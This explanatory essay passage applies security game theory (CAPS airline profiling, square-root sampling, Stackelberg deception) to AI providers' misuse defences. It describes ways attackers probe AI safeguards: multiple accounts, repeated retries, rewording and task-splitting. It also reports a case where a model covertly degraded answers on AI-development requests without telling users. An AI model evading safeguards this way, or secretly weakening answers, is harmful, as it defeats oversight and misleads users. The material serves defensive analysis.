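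The 2017 version also assumes that attackers choose their flight but that chance decides their risk category. Real attackers can get into a low-risk category, for example by building a harmless travel record. This causes the same problem as attackers enrolling in a trusted-traveler programme.

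## How attackers probe and mislead a committed defender

A Stackelberg attacker knows the defender's policy before acting. Real attackers usually have to discover it, and an easy way is to try something harmless and see how the defender responds. They can also use their behavior to mislead the defender into adopting the wrong policy.

### Testing an airport's profile

In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed CAPS, a computer system that chose airline passengers for extra screening. It scored passengers against a secret profile, flagged those with the highest scores on each flight, and added a few others at random. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that secrecy couldn't protect the profile, because passengers notice when staff search their bags or send them to a separate line.

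A terrorist group could send a member on a flight with no weapon. If CAPS flagged that person, the group would try somebody else. Once it found a member whom CAPS repeatedly failed to flag, it would send that member on the real attack. The tests carry little risk, since there is normally no reason to arrest a passenger who has nothing illegal.

Suppose staff can search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an armed attacker 75 percent of the time, and the ordinary check catches one 25 percent of the time. If staff choose everyone at random, they catch

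0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of attackers.

Now suppose CAPS uses the profile to choose 6 percent of passengers and picks the other 2 percent at random. A member whom the profile never flags faces only the random searches, so staff catch

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%.

(Chakrabarti and Strauss call this a difference of four points, but their figures give three.)

One clean flight doesn't guarantee that the profile will ignore a person next time, so the simulations also included groups that required between one and ten clean flights. The real scores were confidential, so the simulations used several possible distributions, with 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and required flights. CAPS did worse than random selection once a group required four clean flights, and after six the profile was useless. A more accurate profile made little difference.

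This comparison covers only groups that test the system. Suppose the profile flags half of the attackers who don't test it, which is close to its record on September 11, 2001, when CAPS failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 hijackers. Staff would then catch 51 percent of these attackers, so random selection would be better overall only if more than 88 percent of attackers tested the system thoroughly first. The argument against profiling is therefore strongest for well-organised groups, which may also do the most damage.

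Improving the ordinary check helps no matter whom the group sends. If the check caught 40 percent of attackers instead of 25, random selection would catch about 43 percent overall. The equivalent for an AI provider is to reduce how much the answers available to everyone help with causing harm.

A mimic could use the same method on an AI service by sending a borderline request from several accounts and keeping the accounts that get a full answer. If the service trusts some accounts more because of their history, that trust works like a low CAPS score.

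### How much extra attention a risky person should get

A defender can also use risk estimates to check risky people only somewhat more often than others. In *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press calculated how much more often under the idealised assumptions that the population contains one offender, the defender's risk estimates are accurate, and each check picks someone at random regardless of whom earlier checks picked.

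Let r_i be the probability that person i is the offender and q_i the probability that any one check picks that person. If i is the offender, finding them takes 1/q_i checks on average. The overall average is therefore

Σ r_i/q_i,

and it is smallest when q_i is proportional to √r_i. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of a traveller who is nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist and should get three times as many screenings.

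Suppose there are 100 people. Ten are high-risk, each with a 5 percent chance of being the offender. The other 90 share the remaining 50 percent equally, so each has about a 0.56 percent chance, one-ninth that of a high-risk person.

| How the defender divides its checks | Average checks if the offender is high-risk | Average checks if the offender is low-risk | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
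| Equally | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 40 | 120 | 80 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk does no better than ignoring risk, because the defender keeps rechecking the same ten people, at least nine of whom are innocent. The square-root rule wastes fewer checks on those ten.

Press assumes that the risks don't depend on how the defender checks. But a group that can choose whom to send will send a low-risk member, and equal checks find that member soonest. The square-root rule therefore suits offenders who can't change how risky they look, and equal checks are better when attackers can easily change it.

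A defender that keeps records can do better than either. If it checked the ten high-risk people first and never checked anyone twice, it would need only about 30 checks on average. An AI provider could work this way because it keeps records of accounts, but a mimic who opens a new account becomes someone the provider hasn't checked.

When a check can miss the offender, the best rate for checking person i is proportional to √(r_i/s_i), where s_i is the probability that a check on that person recognises an offender. In *Sqrt-biased sampling*, Vieira derives this formula from the simpler case in which checks never miss. If a reviewer recognises one kind of misuse only a quarter as often as another that is equally common, the provider should check for it twice as often. A manager who put reviewers wherever they find the most misuse would instead check for it less often.

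### Why the draw has to stay fixed

An airline passenger who wants a second try at a random check needs another ticket and another trip. Someone who uses an AI system can resend a request in seconds. Suppose the system blocks 90 percent of harmful requests and makes a new random decision each time. The probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

The provider can prevent this by making one random decision for each user and storing it. A mimic who sends the request 20 times from one account still has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding. But with 20 accounts the chance is 88 percent again, and a mimic would need ten accounts on average to succeed. If service is worth 100 to the mimic, as in the running example, each account has to cost at least 10 to make this unprofitable.

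Attaching the decision to the task would be better, because everyone who asked for the same harmful thing would get the same result. But the system would have to recognise a request after a mimic rewords it, and a mimic who splits the task into pieces may get a separate draw for each piece.

Fixed decisions also make it harder for honest users to get past a wrongful refusal. If a system wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest requests at random, a second attempt reduces the rate to 0.25 percent. If the decision is fixed, the rate stays at 5 percent, so honest users need another way to challenge a refusal.

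A decision that never changes has the same weakness as the CAPS profile, since an attacker who finds an unchecked account can rely on it staying unchecked. The provider should therefore keep the decision fixed during a task and draw a new one for the next task. An attacker then learns nothing from a harmless test about what will happen during the attack.

The result also has to stay hidden until the check. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* discusses a warning that bar codes on airline boarding passes showed whether a passenger would get a full or limited check. Anyone who could read the code would know the result before leaving for the airport. The article suggests rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint instead.

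### Misleading a defender who learns

To calculate the best commitment, a defender needs to know what the attacker wants. Some algorithms learn this by trying different guard schedules and observing which target the attacker chooses each time. They assume that the attacker responds honestly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) pointed out that the attacker may have good reason to respond dishonestly.

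In *imitative deception*, the attacker consistently behaves as if it had different payoffs. The defender can't distinguish it from an attacker who really has those payoffs, and so commits to the policy that is best against them instead of the one that is best against the attacker's real payoffs.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on target A and 1 from one on target B. A failed attack gives both sides 0.

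If the attacker is honest, the defender learns to guard A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. Each target is then worth 0.75 to the attacker, so it is indifferent between them. The usual assumption is that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers, which here is A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

Suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker attacks A, which is consistent with its pretence, and gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The deception doubles both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss.

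Gan and colleagues proved that in security games like this one, an attacker who can imitate any payoffs does best by leading the defender to its *maximin* strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff whichever target the attacker chooses. The defender could have calculated this strategy from its own payoffs, so it gains nothing by studying the attacker.

Nguyen and Xu (2019) obtained the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. In their example with three targets, the defender guards each target a third of the time if the attacker is honest. By pretending to care more about the other targets, the attacker draws the guard away from target 3 completely and then attacks it. The attacker's payoff rises from 1/3 to 1, while the defender's falls from 1/3 to 0. Lying gains the attacker nothing if its true interests are the exact opposite of the defender's.

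In other Stackelberg games, a different lie may work better. Nguyen and Xu describe two people who want to spend an evening together, but the leader prefers an opera and the follower prefers a basketball game. If the follower acts as though they will go to the game whatever the leader does, the leader's best choice is to go too. The follower has in effect made their own commitment and taken the leader's advantage.

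Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower in any finite game of this kind can efficiently compute an optimal or nearly optimal lie. The damage is limited because the leader can always secure its maximin payoff without learning anything. In one of their examples, the follower's honest payoff is α, between 0 and 1, and lying raises it to 1, a tenfold increase when α is 0.1.

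### Making the lie unprofitable

The attacker's lie works because the attacker can predict exactly how the defender will use what it learns. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender commit in advance to a rule for using that information. For example, the defender could guard A 50 percent of the time and B 49 percent whenever the attacker seems to value them equally. To keep up the pretence, the attacker then has to attack B, where it gains 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would have gained by being honest.

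This adjustment alone isn't enough, because the attacker could behave as if A were worth 1.01 and gain almost as much as before. The defender also can't make the same cut in every case. If it learned the true payoffs and guarded A 75 percent of the time and B 24 percent, the attacker would switch to B, and the defender would lose 0.76 instead of 0.25. The defender needs a rule that covers every type the attacker might imitate.

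Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the best such rule when the list of possible types is finite. For each type, it takes the ratio of the defender's payoff under the rule to the payoff the defender would get if the attacker were honest, and it chooses the rule that makes the lowest ratio as high as possible. The resulting rule also makes honesty the attacker's best choice. The same problem is NP-hard for Stackelberg games in general, so no known method is always fast.

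A simpler defence works without a list of attacker types. In Gan and colleagues' version, the defender still steers an indifferent attacker by guarding one target very slightly less. The defender chooses that target at random, but is more likely to pick one where an attack does less harm. An honest attacker doesn't mind which target it gets, but a liar may have to attack one it doesn't want.

In tests of these defences on randomly generated games, ignoring deception usually did little harm when the attacker could imitate only randomly generated types. It did much more harm when the attacker could imitate a type with interests exactly opposed to the defender's. In that case, the best rule sometimes gained the defender almost as much as it would have gained against an honest attacker, and the random steering usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best rule.

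The model leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning. It also assumes the attacker keeps up the pretence forever, although the attacker could gain more by dropping it at the right moment. Gan and colleagues exclude this because dropping the pretence would reveal the deception.

For an AI provider, a sudden change of behaviour may be the greater danger. Take the earlier case in which service is worth 100 to a mimic, getting caught costs 100, and the provider has to check half of all requests. If it doesn't know this, it might raise the rate until they stop applying. Mimics who stop at 20 percent, as if service were worth only 25 to them, may convince the provider that 20 percent is enough. They gain nothing while they stay away, but when they return, each attempt is worth

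0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

until the provider notices and raises the rate.

This trick requires patience and coordination. Each mimic would rather keep applying while the others hold back, so unrelated criminals would struggle to create such a lull. A single large group could do it more easily. The provider can protect itself by treating a fall in attacks as weak evidence and having its own testers estimate how useful the service would be to an attacker.

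### What secrecy does to honest users

Attackers can study a public policy, so a defender may prefer to keep its policy secret. But honest users can't adapt to a policy they don't know, and their mistakes also hurt the defender.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an institution that designs its rule as if everyone will know it but then keeps it secret. People try to infer the rule from other people's results. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the institution's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public.

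The earlier example with scores from 0 to 100 shows how a small misunderstanding can grow. A true score of at least 50 qualifies and nobody will add more than 10 points, so a public standard of 60 sorts everybody correctly.

Suppose the standard is 60 but secret, and everyone thinks it is 58. Qualified people with true scores between 50 and 58 raise them only to 58, and those between 58 and 60 think they are already safe, so both groups fail. If scores are spread evenly, this two-point mistake leads to wrong decisions for 10 percent of the population. If everyone thinks the standard is 62, only the 2 percent with scores between 50 and 52 lose out, because they think they can't reach it.

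Ghalme and colleagues also simulated secrecy with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an online lending platform. Simulated applicants studied a sample of earlier decisions and changed details such as how much they asked to borrow. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when samples were small, and still by about 4 points when they contained 4,096 decisions. At the smallest sample sizes, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a public rule failed under a secret one.

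Applicants with few connections on the platform had less to learn from. One person in the simulation would have got the loan with her original details. Most of her contacts had failed, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and failed as well.

Secrecy doesn't always increase errors. People's wrong guesses can cancel the institution's own mistakes by chance, and an institution that could predict those guesses could design its rule around them. These experiments also give everyone the same kind of information, whether or not they deserve acceptance. But on an AI service, a mimic with many accounts can test a rule hundreds of times, while an honest professional may ask only once. Secrecy could then leave honest users knowing less about the rule than mimics do.

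A provider can publish some details of its defense and withhold others. Honest users need to know what evidence to supply and how to challenge a refusal, but not a classifier's exact threshold or when a random check will happen. The overall rate of checking is worth publishing, because checks can't deter a mimic who doesn't know about them.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it briefly used a safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models. Unlike the fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, this safeguard gave users no notice. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety, as reprinted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's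 internal activations.

The safeguard covered work such as building systems to train large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

In a post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, said the company had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. This is the Carnival Booth problem again, since users who see a notice know to try different wording but may not realise when a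 hidden safeguard has made an answer worse.

AI researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that customers who connected through their own software would get a reason. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction entirely.

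A safeguard with more false positives can still be better for honest users. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects one honest request in 10,000 and a visible one affects ten. A visible refusal deprives the user of service worth 10, while a hidden one might leave the user 30 worse off because they rely on a bad answer. The direct losses are then 30 for the hidden safeguard and 100 for the visible one. But if hidden weakening makes every user lose 0.1 to checking whether an answer is genuine, that adds about 1,000 to the hidden safeguard's total, mostly borne by people it never affected.

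The protection might not have lasted either. A competitor could run the code that Fable 5 wrote or compare it with another model's. The system card also disclosed that the safeguard existed, so competitors knew to look for it.

### Random checks on an AI service

Fable 5's hidden safeguard responded to the subject of a request rather than selecting users at random. The access terms OpenAI and Anthropic set out in late 2026 also describe no random checks. Either company might use such checks internally, so it is unclear whether any major AI provider randomizes its checks.

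Automated checks need less randomization than port patrols, because a classifier can examine every request, whereas a port has too few boats to guard every dock. Random selection would be most useful for human review, which is scarcer. A provider could send reviewers a random sample of apparently harmless work, including work from vetted accounts. This would also give it evidence about attackers its classifiers miss.

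Physical patrols have some protection against probing that an AI service lacks. Each test of CAPS required a flight and a person whom staff might remember. An attacker can test an AI service many times in an hour and replace any account the provider closes, as operators of large fraudulent account networks have done. If one attacker finds wording that works, others can copy it.

The AI provider can respond faster, though. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought the CAPS profile probably stayed the same for long periods, because the Justice Department reviewed it only occasionally. A provider can retrain a classifier in days or weeks. If attackers need four days to find a gap, a provider that closes gaps every seven days leaves them three days to use it, and one that closes gaps every four days leaves them none. Frequent changes do much less against an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer.

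Fast updates also make it harder for the provider to keep a commitment. Mimics can't count on a published rate of random checks if it may change next week, and honest users have to keep learning new rules. The provider could avoid much of this by updating its detectors often while keeping that rate and the requirements for honest users stable.
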